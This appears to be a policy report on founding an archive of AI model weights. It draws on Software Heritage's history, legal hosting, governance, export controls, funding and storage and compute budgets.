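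With a closed model, only the developer and the archive would have the weights, so researchers would have to accept the archive's rules to study its copy. The archive could require approved projects, published results or supervised access, and shut out anyone who broke the agreement. It would have more difficulty with the developer, which can decline to deposit anything. The mandate therefore has to attract developers without giving them control of the archive.

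### Choosing what to collect

Collecting everything would be much harder for models than it was for code. Models are large, and fine-tuning often changes most of a model's weights slightly, so an archive can't save much space by storing the shared parts once. If the 3 million models on Hugging Face averaged 10 gigabytes each, a full copy would take up 30 petabytes, fifteen times as much as Software Heritage's compressed collection. But predicting which models will matter is no easier than it was for code, since a small team's variant may become the basis of a popular model.

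A model archive could instead list every model and store only some of them. An entry with the name, developer, date, parent model and fingerprint takes up almost no space. The archive could keep the weights of every model above a certain size that was trained from scratch, every model that others have built on, and a random sample of the rest. The sample would catch some of the models whose importance nobody foresaw. Publishing these rules would make it harder for developers to accuse the staff of favouritism.

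The rules need to define what counts as a public model. Software Heritage copies whatever code it finds in public, and advertises that it can track code companies have leaked by accident. An archive that treated weights the same way might distribute a stolen frontier model. A model archive should collect only weights that the developer published or allowed others to publish.

Besides the weights, the archive needs at least the code that runs them and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that a language model works with. To help investigate past harm, it also needs the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the developer gives the model before each conversation, and any safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. An investigator with only the weights might blame the model for advice that a filter would have stopped, or miss an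 instruction that caused the problem.

System prompts take up little space, but developers change them often and would have to send every version with its dates. Safety filters are more sensitive because a developer may still be using them to protect its newest models, and anyone who obtained a copy could look for ways around them.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, let researchers see when a model acquired an ability. Each can be as large as the finished model. A hundred checkpoints of Kimi K3 at two bytes per weight would fill 556 terabytes, more than a quarter of what Software Heritage stores. The archive could accept checkpoints that a developer has published, but shouldn't require them when a developer deposits a model.

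The archive should also bind itself never to run models for profit. Otherwise a developer that deposited a model might be helping to create a competitor. The archive should still be free to charge some fees, because large models are expensive to run and it may have to ask researchers to cover part of the cost. It could also charge companies for confirming that a file is the one the developer released, since this does not involve running the model.

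### A sample mandate

The draft below covers published and closed models in one document. The right-hand column is a guess at how a closed-weight developer would respond, based on what it could lose.

| Clause | Could a closed-weight developer accept it? |
|---|---|
| **1. Purpose.** The archive collects and preserves AI models, and makes them available for research, public accountability and history as far as this mandate allows. | Yes. |
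| **2. Published models.** The archive lists every model published with its developer's permission, and stores those that meet its public selection rules. | Yes. This does not affect its closed models. |
| **3. Closed models.** The archive accepts unpublished weights under a written agreement with the developer. It asks for retired models first. | Yes, since depositing is voluntary. |
| **4. Contents.** A deposit includes the final weights in their most precise form, the code needed to run them, the documentation, and the system prompts and safety filters used with the public service. | In part. Weights and documentation are the easiest to agree on. Code and filters that the developer still uses are the hardest. |
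| **5. No profit from models.** The archive never sells models or runs them for profit. It may recover the cost of giving researchers access. | Yes. It would probably insist on this. |
| **6. Use.** Published models remain available under their own licences. Nobody may run, study or copy a closed model, except to keep it safe, until the conditions in its deposit agreement are met. | Yes, if it helps to write the conditions. |
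| **7. Copies.** Independent institutions in at least two countries hold copies of every model. | Probably not for closed models. A second copy at a site it has approved is more realistic. |
| **8. Openness.** The archive publishes its software, its rules and a yearly list of its holdings. | Mostly. It may want to keep security details and the names of internal models secret. |
| **9. Permanence.** No funder, host or developer can change the purpose, permit profit-making or withdraw a deposited model on its own authority. | Only with an exception for dangerous models. |

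The clause on copies would be difficult because each extra copy of secret weights, unlike a copy of public code, gives thieves another place to attack. The archive could agree to keep fewer copies at first and add more once open-weight models match the deposited one.

The longest argument would probably be over whether the archive must keep models permanently. A developer will want to be able to destroy a model that turns out to be very dangerous, as Häggström recommends, but it might use the same power to destroy evidence in a lawsuit. The archive could let the developer ask for deletion and leave the decision to people who work for neither the archive nor the developer. They should not grant a request merely because the developer has changed its mind or has a new owner.

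An archive that insisted on every clause from the start would probably receive no closed models. It could apply the same clauses about purpose, profit and use to everybody, and negotiate the contents and the number of copies for each deposit. Even a deposit of only weights and documentation would be worth accepting, because the developer might add the code later but could not recreate lost weights.

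## Choosing a legal home and a governing board

A written mandate needs an organisation to sign the deposit agreements, employ the staff, own the disks and answer in court if a model leaks. Whoever does these things can usually close the archive too. Software Heritage has left most of these responsibilities to Inria and the Inria Foundation. This has worked well enough for public code, which anyone may copy, but a developer considering depositing secret weights would have more reason to ask who controls the host.

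### From Inria project to hosted foundation

Software Heritage's first advisory board, in place from about 2017, helped launch it out of an Inria project, according to Software Heritage's *The next chapter* (2025). In 2018, to manage money, it became a hosted foundation (*fondation abritée*) inside the Inria Foundation, which is a fund with its own purpose but no legal personality. On 25 June 2025 it announced a second advisory board, whose main job is to help it move to a more autonomous structure.

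The new board advises on partnerships and on the legal form, funding and team an independent archive would need. In January 2026 Software Heritage described the goal as a "fully independent, global multi-stakeholder organization". In March, nine months after announcing the board, it still described the Inria Foundation as its host and spoke of securing institutional support by 2030. It did not name a legal form or country for the new body in any of these announcements.

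In *Software Heritage, the universal source code archive*, Di Cosmo (2020) urged France and Europe to help create the independent non-profit that the founders had wanted from the start. Six years later the archive is still part of a French foundation, probably because the arrangement is convenient and nothing has forced a change. Anyone who puts a model archive in a temporary legal home should expect it to stay there for years.

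### What a hosted foundation can and cannot do

To create a hosted foundation, founders irrevocably commit money or other assets to an existing foundation, which promises to use them for an agreed purpose. The Inria Foundation is a *fondation partenariale*, a type that French universities and research institutes can set up. The head of the Versailles education authority authorised it on 6 February 2017, according to Fondation Inria's *Contrat d’Adhésion au Consortium VidjilNet*. Article L.719-13 of the education code lets such a foundation accept assets for a hosted foundation without creating a new legal person, according to Université Toulouse Capitole's *Statuts Fondation française de l'espace* (2025).

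The *Guide de la fondation de coopération scientifique* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2024), published by the French research ministry, explains how one foundation hosts another. It covers a closely related type of foundation, so the Inria Foundation's rules may differ on some points. In both types, only the host is a legal entity, so the host signs the contracts, pays the bills and takes full responsibility for what the hosted foundation does. In 2025, for example, the American Sloan Foundation made a $575,000 grant for tools that build on Software Heritage to the Inria Foundation, with Di Cosmo listed as the investigator (Sloan Foundation, *Inria Foundation*, 2025).

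Staffing works the same way. The hosted foundation decides whom it needs, but the host employs them, and the ministry advises hosts to approve a hiring plan first. The Inria Foundation had an average of only four employees in 2019, plus one person on loan from Inria, according to KPMG's *Rapport du commissaire aux comptes sur les comptes annuels* (2020). The foundation can't have employed more than a few of the people who ran the archive, so Inria presumably employed most of the others.

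Ownership is more scattered. The host records a hosted foundation's assets in its own accounts, as a French minister confirmed in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The Inria Foundation's 2019 accounts list Software Heritage as one of five dedicated funds, with a balance that grew from €66,029 to €303,636 that year. The Digital Public Goods Alliance lists both Inria and the Inria Foundation as owners of the archive. Software Heritage (2020) asks programmers who contribute to the archive's software to sign an agreement giving Inria a licence. CEA-List, another French state research institute, houses some of the storage and set aside 2,000 terabytes for it, according to its *Software Heritage, preserving software source code* (2023).

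A hosted foundation makes some of its own decisions through a committee of founders' representatives and experts chosen by the founders, with a seat for the host. The host must carry out the committee's decisions if they fit the host's own purpose and statutes. The foundation's freedom depends on the hosting agreement, which also sets the management fee, the duration and the terms for closing the foundation. A founder should spend more time on this agreement than on choosing the host, because a later director of the host may be less generous.

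The host's board votes on whether to dissolve a hosted foundation. The Inria Foundation has not dissolved Software Heritage, but it did transfer another programme, InriaSoft, to Inria at Inria's wish. InriaSoft supported long-lived open-source software from Inria's research teams. Inria decided that software was central to its strategy and that its own legal and tax position suited the programme better. An Inria committee backed the transfer on 25 October 2018, the foundation's board approved it on 6 November, and Inria's head signed off on 12 November. The staff moved on 1 December. The formal decisions took eighteen days, though everyone involved may have been happy with the transfer.

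Hosting lets work start almost at once, because the host already has a bank account, an auditor and the right to give donors tax receipts. French government inspectors, in a report on the site Vie publique, considered a hosted project's lack of legal personality an effective way to control risk, because the host alone is responsible for any trouble and so has good reason to supervise the project.

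The same rule is a weakness for secret weights. At the end of 2019 the Inria Foundation had total assets of €1.7 million. A developer whose weights leaked from a hosted archive would have to sue a foundation of roughly that size, and could never recover its losses. The host would also be risking all its other programmes for the sake of one. A careful host would probably refuse closed models, or insist on so much control over them that the archive would have little left to decide.

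Software Heritage also can't leave its host without the host's cooperation. The Inria Foundation would have to hand over the money and the sponsors' contracts. Inria would have to release the staff and transfer the software agreement, which it may transfer to any non-profit that takes over the mission. Somebody would also have to renegotiate the partnership with UNESCO, because Inria signed it. Inria says it supports the archive, and there is no reason to doubt it, but an archive of AI models should not have to depend on its host's goodwill when it leaves.

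### Who has influence over Software Heritage

On paper, authority traces back to the French state. The French president appointed Bruno Sportisse head of Inria by decree in 2018, according to ERCIM News' *Bruno Sportisse appointed CEO of Inria and President of ERCIM EEIG* (2018). Sportisse has also chaired the Inria Foundation, according to a company profile, Motherbase's *Fondation Inria*. The foundation's director general, Henri Verdier, was France's ambassador for digital affairs from 2018 to 2025 and used to run the government's IT department, according to Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*. The Inria Foundation is a *fondation partenariale*, and such foundations need the administration's permission to change their statutes, according to Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Les caractéristiques des fondations de l’ESRI*.

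This doesn't mean that the government interferes. Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, the two founders, are still the archive's chief executive and chief scientist, and they seem to set its direction. Verdier has said that nobody must be allowed to capture the archive. But if the founders and the French state disagreed about something important, the state's appointees would hold the legal powers, and the founders would have only their reputation and the staff's loyalty.

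The advisory board is much more international than the line of authority. Its fourteen members include Kazu Yamaji of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, Claudia Bauzer Medeiros of the Brazilian university UNICAMP, Paul Ginsparg of Cornell, Peter Wang of the software company Anaconda and Mike Milinkovich, who runs the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Software Heritage lists four of the fourteen as affiliated with Inria, more than any other institution. This matters less than it would on a governing board because the members only give advice.

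Oscar Valenzuela, another board member, works on open source at Amazon. Amazon's cloud division is a sponsor, and its statement on Software Heritage's *Sponsors* page is dated 19 June 2025, six days before the archive announced the board. The appointment may have nothing to do with the sponsorship, since Amazon employs many experts in open source and Software Heritage needs some. The list also doesn't describe any member as a sponsor's representative. The same appointment would be harder to defend at a model archive, because Amazon sells access to AI models and makes its own. Other developers would want to know whether its employee could see their deposits.

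A sponsor can influence the archive without a board seat if the archive needs its money to pay engineers. An adviser can also have influence, especially one asked to design the new organisation, because early choices about seats and votes are hard to undo. A founder should therefore keep anyone with a commercial interest in deposited models off the committee that drafts the statutes, and consult them separately.

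### What UNESCO contributes

UNESCO mainly gives Software Heritage standing. In *Software Heritage nous détaille la convention entre Inria et l'UNESCO* (2017), published by the French technology site Next INpact, Di Cosmo described three pillars of the project. Inria supplied most of the science and technology, and partners brought money, engineers' time and storage. The project lacked the third pillar, recognition that its mission mattered, until UNESCO provided it after what Di Cosmo called a long fight. He also said that people must not see Software Heritage as a purely French affair, which is easier to avoid with a UN agency as partner.

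The 2017 framework agreement led to joint events and to a method for recovering the code of historic software, which Inria, UNESCO and the University of Pisa developed. In November 2018, experts met at UNESCO and drew up the Paris Call, a set of recommendations that included support for an international infrastructure to store source code. Under the five-year programme announced in 2026, the partners want governments to adopt policies that protect digital public goods.

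UNESCO does not appear to pay for the archive or supervise it. Di Cosmo counted money as the partners' contribution, and Inria (2026) mentioned no UNESCO funding when it announced the renewal. No member of the advisory board is affiliated with UNESCO. The agreement is also unlikely to give the archive legal immunity. UN agencies have immunity for their own premises, property and staff, but the Inria Foundation is subject to French law. A French court could order it to hand over a disk, as it could any other foundation.

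A model archive should still seek UNESCO's support, which would help with libraries, universities and many governments. That support would count for less with American developers and won't persuade American officials that the archive is neutral, because the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

### A neutral archive in a country with an AI industry

In a January 2026 announcement, Inria called Software Heritage a neutral, non-commercial archive and also "strategic infrastructure" for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. In the same announcement, Inria described its own purpose as serving France's digital sovereignty. Software Heritage's 2025 activity report calls the archive a pillar of European sovereignty and quotes President Macron's appeal for a European initiative to build on it.

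For public code, sovereignty and neutrality are compatible. Software Heritage notes that about three-quarters of the world's public software is on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If GitHub cut off a country for political reasons, an independent copy would protect users there. A copy in France protects a Brazilian university as well as a French ministry, and France loses nothing when Brazilians use it. Di Cosmo made this argument in 2020, when he called access to source code a matter of sovereignty for all nations.

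Closed weights are different because if a French state institute such as Inria held those of an American model, France would gain an advantage by using them and little by leaving them locked. Inria works on AI, creates start-ups, forms partnerships with companies and lists digital technology for defence among its fields. France also has a leading AI developer, Mistral AI. Even if nobody at Inria ever opened the file, Anthropic's lawyers would have to consider what a future French government might ask for in a crisis.

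Inria would not be a neutral custodian for closed models, because it answers to one government and works closely with possible competitors. An American or Chinese state institute would be no better, since Anthropic and Moonshot AI would be equally wary of a laboratory in the other's country.

Open-weight models are much less of a problem. The archive can store Kimi K3 without Moonshot AI's trust, and a host state that wanted to misuse the model could download it like anyone else. But the state could still order the archive to remove a model or stop serving certain countries.

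### When a government forbids the transfer

A developer's own government may block it from depositing a model abroad. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A government that can stop a company from offering a model as a service could presumably also stop it from sending the weights to a foundation in Paris or Geneva, since the weights would give the recipient far more than access to the service does.

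The US government has also tried to regulate the export of weights directly. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The order against Anthropic suggests that officials can act without a special rule for weights. An archive can't plan around case-by-case decisions as it could around a published threshold, so it should ask for written permission before each foreign deposit of a closed American model.

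US export law generally still applies to American technology after it leaves the country. A Swiss archive holding a Claude model might need permission from the US government before letting an Indian researcher use the model, even if Anthropic had agreed. The deposit agreement should specify who applies for permission and what happens to the model file if the government refuses.

Retired models should be easier to move across borders than new ones. Governments restrict exports mainly to protect a lead, and by the time a model is retired, open-weight models have usually caught up with it. Officials might still block the transfer out of caution, since they lose nothing by refusing.

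An archive could avoid the export by keeping the closed weights in the developer's own country. It would need a sister organisation there with the same mandate and an overlapping board. OSGeo, a non-profit for open-source mapping software, has similarly set up a Dutch foundation beside its American one (OSGeo (2026)). The US government could still seize or block a copy of Anthropic's weights held in the United States, but it could do the same to Anthropic's own copy. The deposit would still protect the model if Anthropic went bankrupt or changed its mind, which are more likely dangers.

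### Four possible homes

The scores in the table run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are rough judgements about an archive meant to hold closed models as well as open ones.

| Legal home | Real precedent | Speed | Independence | Legal protection | Depositor trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted foundation | Software Heritage in the Inria Foundation | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent foundation in a small state | OSGeo's foundation in the Netherlands | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
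| Treaty body | CERN | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Consortium of national institutions | ERCIM | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

**A hosted foundation** is the fastest option to set up but the least independent. It would score higher for trust if its host were a university in a small country than if it were a state institute with its own AI programme. In either case, the host would still sign every contract and bear every risk.

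**An independent foundation in a small state** can sign its own contracts and choose its own staff. The founders of OSGeo's Dutch body signed its documents on 20 July 2026. The body is a *stichting*, a foundation with no members or shareholders, so no company could buy it the way Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. Internet Archive Switzerland is another example. A small state with no leading AI developer also has less to gain from the weights, but it may struggle to resist pressure from a large state, so this option scores only 3 for legal protection.

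Becoming independent late can be difficult. The Eclipse Foundation moved its membership from an American organisation to a Belgian one, and in March 2026 it had 304 member organisations, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The foundation's *A message from the Executive Director* (2026) attributes the fall to the move. Software Heritage can get first-hand advice on such a move because Milinkovich, Eclipse's executive director, sits on its advisory board. A new archive would avoid these difficulties by becoming independent while it has few contracts to transfer.

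**A treaty body** would have the best legal protection. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has agreements with Switzerland and France that keep their police from entering its premises without consent. But a treaty takes years to set up. UNESCO's members called for regional research laboratories in June 1950, and the CERN convention took effect in September 1954. A model archive that took as long would miss several generations of models. It would be most useful if both the United States and China joined, but that would probably lengthen the negotiations. A treaty body is also subject to politics because governments run it, even though it is independent of any one of them. CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

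**A consortium of national institutions** would share control among several countries and could use existing buildings and staff. But one institute's leader can easily end up leading the whole group. Sportisse, for example, became president of ERCIM, which brings together European research institutes in computing and mathematics, as well as head of Inria. ERCIM's legal form, the European Economic Interest Grouping, also gives members unlimited liability for the group's debts. National institutes might accept that liability for a research newsletter and some joint projects, but probably not for an archive of trade secrets. Developers would also have to trust every member with access to the weights.

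An independent foundation is the best choice for closed models. There might not be time to set one up if the archive wants to copy open weights before Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, so the archive could begin inside a host and take only published models. It should become independent before it accepts its first closed model. A consortium could be useful later, with each member institution keeping a copy of the open collection.

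### Board rules that make capture harder

An independent foundation can still fall under the control of a funder or a government. Good board rules can make this slow and visible, though not impossible. Suppose a cloud company that develops AI models pays 30% of the archive's budget and has a seat on its board. Years ago it deposited a closed model that it has since retired. A family is now suing the company over advice the model gave, and the company asks the archive to delete its copy, saying the model is dangerous.

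**Companies and countries should hold a limited share of seats.** Sponsors and depositors together should hold less than a third of the votes, and so should people from any one country. Companies under the same owner should count as one, so Nvidia and Hugging Face would share a seat after the sale. Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Statuts type FRUP fondations reconnues d'utilité publique* (2020), the French government's model for independent foundations, already divides the board into groups of seats. In the dispute, even if the cloud company persuaded every other company on the board that an archive should obey its depositors, the companies would still lose the vote unless they convinced a good number of the librarians, scientists and public representatives.

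**Sponsors should stay out of decisions about models.** React, a software tool for building websites, moved to a foundation hosted by the Linux Foundation. Each of the foundation's eight founding members, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, has a seat on its board (React, 2026). The people who write and maintain the software make the technical decisions separately, so that no single company is overrepresented (React, 2025). A model archive could let sponsors help set the budget and leave deposits, access and deletion to others. The cloud company could then argue for a smaller budget, but its request for deletion would go to the mandate's outside panel. It could still threaten to stop paying, so the archive would need enough savings to refuse.

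**Directors should declare their interests and leave the room.** The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche strongly recommends that hosts extend their declarations of interest to the committees of hosted foundations. The archive should also require directors with an interest to stay out of the discussion, because abstaining from the vote does little if they have already argued their case. Under these rules, the cloud company's director would have declared the lawsuit when it began. The board would have met without that director to discuss how to protect the evidence, and the minutes would have recorded the absence.

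**The whole board should hire and dismiss the chief executive.** In the ministry's standard arrangement, the chair appoints and removes the chief executive after hearing the board's opinion, so a sponsor needs to win over only one person. In 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted a different arrangement for the charity Apprentis d'Auteuil, whose board makes the decision itself. If the archive's chief executive refused to delete the model, the company might privately suggest a replacement to the chair. With the decision left to the full board, the chair would have to present the case to its members and give reasons, and the company's board member could not vote.

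**Changes to the mandate should be slow.** A French foundation of the type in the ministry's guide must normally hold two votes, two to nine months apart, to change its statutes. Three-quarters of the members must agree, and the government must then approve the change. One vote is enough if it is unanimous. The archive should copy the waiting period but not the exception for unanimous votes, since a fully captured board would be unanimous. If the cloud company won a first vote to let depositors withdraw their models, the archive would have to publish the result. The family's lawyers, other depositors and the press would then have at least two months to object before the second vote.

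**The archive should have a right to leave its host.** This matters most if the archive starts as a hosted foundation. The contributor agreement for Software Heritage's code allows Inria to pass it on to a non-profit successor. A model archive's hosting agreement should require the host to hand over the money, contracts, files, software and name within six months if the archive's committee asks. If the cloud company also funded a large laboratory at the host university, and the university's president wanted the dispute to go away, the committee could then move the archive instead of giving in. The company would have to consent to moving its own closed model, so its deposit agreement should give that consent in advance.

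**Publishing requests from sponsors and governments.** The archive should publish, within thirty days, any request to delete, alter or restrict a model, unless the law forbids publication. The cloud company would know this before it wrote its letter, so it would probably not write if it mainly wanted to get rid of evidence. If it believed the model was dangerous, it could still send the technical details to the panel in confidence, and the public would see only that it had asked.

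These rules would protect the archive less from a government than from a sponsor. A sponsor can only persuade or threaten the board, but the host state can obtain a court order, and directors who ignore it may go to prison. The archive could promise to challenge such orders and to publish them when the law allows. For open models, the surest remedy is a copy in another country under a separate board that the order doesn't bind. For closed models, a second copy would need the developer's agreement, and perhaps its government's.

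## Paying for the archive

Software Heritage relies on yearly contributions from sponsors and libraries, project grants, and staff and offices that Inria provides. This support has kept the archive running for ten years, though its director has begun to ask European governments for much more. An archive of models would store less data and could probably manage on a similar budget. Choosing funders would be harder, because most of the companies with an interest in paying for the archive also make the models it would collect.

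### Who pays for Software Heritage

Inria funded the project alone at first. According to the French newspaper Usine digitale, it committed €500,000 a year for three years. Pépin (2018), who interviewed Di Cosmo, reported that the budget had grown to between €800,000 and €1 million a year by the time the archive opened to the public in June 2018. Nearly half of that came from Inria. About ten sponsors had joined, led by Intel, Microsoft and the French bank Société Générale. The minimum contribution was €100,000. Ten sponsors paying that much every year would have brought in more than the part of the budget Inria didn't cover, so some of them presumably paid less or spread the sum over several years.

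Software Heritage has since set prices for sponsorship. Its *Membership Program* gives the 2024–2025 terms for the organization's interest group on source code and AI. Each membership level includes the benefits of the levels below it.

| Level | Yearly payment | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | over €50,000 | A place at the general assembly, and deposit of code to make models more transparent |
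| Platinum, tier 1 | over €100,000 | AI working group |
| Platinum, tier 2 | over €150,000 | Technical advisory board |
| Platinum, tier 3 | over €200,000 | "Contribute to Platform Stability" |
| Diamond | over €250,000 | Strategic advisory board |

A parallel group for organisations that deposit their own code has a lower starting fee of €25,000 a year, according to Software Heritage's *Membership Program* (2024). Some open-source licences require a company to supply the source code behind its products for years. The company can deposit the code once, receive an identifier for it and have the archive supply it, instead of paying to do so itself.

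In both groups, only the highest payment buys a seat on the strategic advisory board. A model archive shouldn't sell even advisory seats, because a company could then buy a say in how the archive treats its models at a known price.

Software Heritage had 25 sponsors in 2025, one more than the year before. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2024) contains statements from many of them. The sponsors include public bodies such as the atomic energy commission CEA and the national research organisation CNRS, universities such as the Sorbonne, and companies such as Microsoft, Google, Huawei, Intel, ServiceNow and Hugging Face. Nvidia will own one of the sponsors if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

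Sponsors rarely say what they pay, but CNRS announced in 2020 that it would give €100,000 a year. Antoine Petit headed CNRS at the time. Six years earlier, as director of Inria, he had encouraged Di Cosmo to propose the project. Petit deserves credit for supporting it twice, but his role also means that two of the archive's important public funders came to it through the same person.

Libraries began to contribute in November 2023. The Global Sustainability Coalition for Open Science Services (SCOSS), which helps such services raise money, selected Software Heritage for its fifth funding round. Software Heritage then asked libraries, archives and research funders to pledge annual donations for three years. They can pay the full sum in advance, and those that join through a purchasing consortium get a 25% discount, according to Software Heritage's *Archives and Libraries Interest Group Members*.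 The archive's 2025 activity report lists 26 members. Thirteen are in Canada, Switzerland and Australia, which makes the libraries more international than the public sponsors.

Project grants come from several places:

- The French government pays for CodeCommons, the project to prepare code for AI developers, through its investment programme France 2030.
- France's national open science fund gave €300,000 between 2020 and 2022, according to the website Ouvrir la science.
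- The Sloan Foundation's grant of $575,000 pays for a two-year project to help universities keep track of their software.
- The European Union has supported projects to connect the archive with other research services. It also funded a grant through the Dutch foundation NLnet that paid two outside companies, Octobus and Tweag, to extend what the archive can do, as Software Heritage (2020) announced.

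In January 2026, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for the upkeep of important open-source software, agreed with Software Heritage that the archive would systematically save the projects the agency supports. Software Heritage's announcement (2026) mentions no payment to the archive, so the agency may not be a funder, and the agreement may have brought the archive more prestige than money.

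Inria's support in kind is harder to add up. The Inria Foundation's 2019 accounts, which KPMG audited, value the free offices from Inria at €23,106 and the work of one employee on loan at €85,247. Both sums cover all the foundation's programmes. Inria's largest gift to the archive is probably the salaries of engineers on its own payroll, which don't appear in the foundation's accounts.

### What it probably costs to run

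Software Heritage's activity report for 2025 contains no accounts, and the most recent public total seems to be Pépin's from 2018. The Inria Foundation's accounts for 2019 don't provide a newer one, because they combine the income for all its programmes, which came to €1.23 million that year. Sponsors had promised the foundation another €205,000, including €50,000 from Intel, €30,000 from Nvidia and €25,000 from Google, but the accounts don't show which programmes this was for. Some of it may have been for scikit-learn, a machine-learning tool that the foundation also supports.

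The size of the team allows a rough estimate of the archive's current yearly budget. In 2018 about ten people worked on the archive, six of them full-time. Dividing the lower budget of €800,000 by ten gives €80,000 per person, including a share of the hardware and other costs. If the four part-timers each worked half the week, the team had the equivalent of eight full-time posts, and the higher budget of €1 million gives €125,000 per post. The archive now has about 20 people, so at those rates its budget would be between €1.6 million and €2.5 million. Adding a fifth for inflation gives roughly €2 million to €3 million a year.

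This estimate assumes that most of the 20 people work full-time and that salaries and hardware make up about the same shares of the budget as in 2018. It leaves out what partners spend on mirrors and on their own part of CodeCommons. The estimate fits the sponsor list reasonably well. If 25 sponsors paid an average of €50,000 and 26 libraries an average of €5,000, they would bring in about €1.4 million, and Inria and project grants would have to cover the rest.

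### Where the income is weak

Most of this money is pledged for short terms, with sponsors committing for one year or three and libraries for similar periods. A library that made a three-year pledge at the start of the SCOSS campaign would have to decide around now whether to renew it. Many sponsors can also fail to renew at the same time. In April 2020, the Inria Foundation warned in its accounts that the pandemic had cancelled most meetings with possible donors and might put existing donations at risk. An archive has to keep running even if its sponsors need two years to recover.

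Project grants are temporary, and funders like to pay for something new. NLnet's grant, for example, paid Octobus to improve how the archive handles Mercurial, a tool for recording changes to code. Once such a grant is spent, the archive has one more feature and must find money elsewhere to maintain it. Early on, Di Cosmo told Pépin that an ordinary research project wouldn't do because it would last barely three or four years. He said a start-up could raise tens of millions by promising machine learning on code, but nobody knew what would happen to it after four years.

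The list of funders also looks more varied than it is. Inria, CNRS, CEA, the research ministry, the government's IT department, the open science fund and France 2030 all depend on the French state budget, as do most of the university sponsors. A finance minister who cut research spending could reduce the funding from nearly all of them in a single year.

Software Heritage acknowledges that it needs a better way to fund itself. Its 2024 membership brochure says that contributions will help "bring the infrastructure to operational and financial maturity", which implies that it had not yet reached that point. The following year it asked its new advisory board to help develop a "sustainable financial model". Neither the brochure nor the request to the board says what that model might be.

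Di Cosmo's recent talks suggest that he hopes for European public money. In *Software as Critical Infrastructure*, a talk given in March, Di Cosmo (2026) asked European Commission officials to "unlock funding now to close the gap", and put the sum at about €20 million to €40 million. He called this "table stakes", meaning the minimum needed to take part. It equals seven to twenty years of the archive's estimated spending, so he presumably has a large expansion in mind. His slides describe an archive that could keep Europe's software industry working if GitHub or another major site failed. In *From Dependence to Resilience*, given in Pisa two months later, Di Cosmo (2026) urged public administrations and companies to join as members, run mirrors and contribute.

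### A budget for 200 models

Suppose a model archive keeps 200 models, each with about a trillion weights stored in 2 terabytes. One copy of the archive takes up 400 terabytes and three copies take up 1,200 terabytes, which is less than Software Heritage stores.

Ordinary cloud storage at €20 per terabyte a month would cost €288,000 a year for the three copies. Software Heritage kept one of its copies on Microsoft's cloud service in 2018, when it had 200 terabytes of code. That was sensible for public code, but developers of closed models would be unlikely to agree to store their weights with a competitor. A model archive would do better to buy its own disks. At €100 per terabyte, including servers and spare disks, the equipment would cost €120,000 and last about five years, which comes to €24,000 a year. Space and electricity at three sites might add €36,000 a year, for a total of €60,000.

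The hardware for running models costs far more. A machine for a 2-terabyte model would cost about €3 million and draw about 64 kilowatts, based on the Chinese writer 快刀青衣's estimate for Kimi K3, adjusted for the larger file. With three machines, the archive could run three models at a time. Spread over five years, they would cost €1.8 million a year, plus about €250,000 a year for electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

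The table gives one budget for an archive that only stores models and another for one that also runs them. The prices are rounded assumptions meant to show proportions, and a founder should replace them with real quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Keeping models only | Keeping and running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Three copies on the archive's own disks | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Staff | 12 people, or 16 if the archive runs models, at €100,000 each | €1,200,000 | €1,600,000 |
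| Security | €200,000 for each of three sites | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Offices, lawyers, insurance and audits | Lump sum | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| Machines for running models | Three, replaced every five years, plus electricity | none | €2,050,000 |
| **Total per year** | | **€2,100,000** | **€4,550,000** |

An archive that only keeps models would spend more than half its money on staff and about 3% on storage. If disks cost three times as much as assumed, the total would rise by only €48,000. The best place to look for large savings would therefore be staff. The archive could begin with open models, which need fewer lawyers and hardly any protection against theft. It might then need only five people and no special security, and cost well under €1 million in total.

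If the archive also runs models, the machines become the largest expense, at 45% of the total. But the archive might need fewer chips, because 快刀青衣 was pricing a machine for a company, and a few researchers could accept slower answers. With a quarter of the hardware, the cost would fall to about €500,000 a year and staff would again be the largest expense.

The archive may not need its own machines for open models. Software Heritage has run tests on a computing cluster at the university in Grenoble and is preparing to use Adastra, a French supercomputer. A model archive could ask for time on public computers in the same way. It couldn't do this with a closed model unless the developer agreed to put the weights on somebody else's machine.

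### Turning the yearly cost into an endowment

An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests and doesn't spend. If the archive spends only what the fund earns above inflation, the fund keeps its value and can pay the same costs indefinitely. The amount needed is the yearly cost divided by the real return (the return after inflation and investment fees). At a real return of 3%, an archive that only keeps models, at a cost of €2.1 million a year, would need €70 million. An archive that also runs them would need about €152 million.

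Storage alone would need an endowment of only €2 million, or €10,000 for each of the 200 models, which would keep three copies of a large model on working disks for ever. If each model also has to cover its share of staff, security and all other costs, the endowment per model is €350,000.

These calculations are a little optimistic. Most of the money goes on salaries, which tend to rise faster than prices over long periods. If the archive's costs grew one percentage point faster than inflation, the calculation would have to use 2% instead of 3%, and the endowment would have to be €105 million instead of €70 million. A few bad years on the stock market soon after the start could also do lasting damage, because the archive would be selling investments at low prices to pay its staff.

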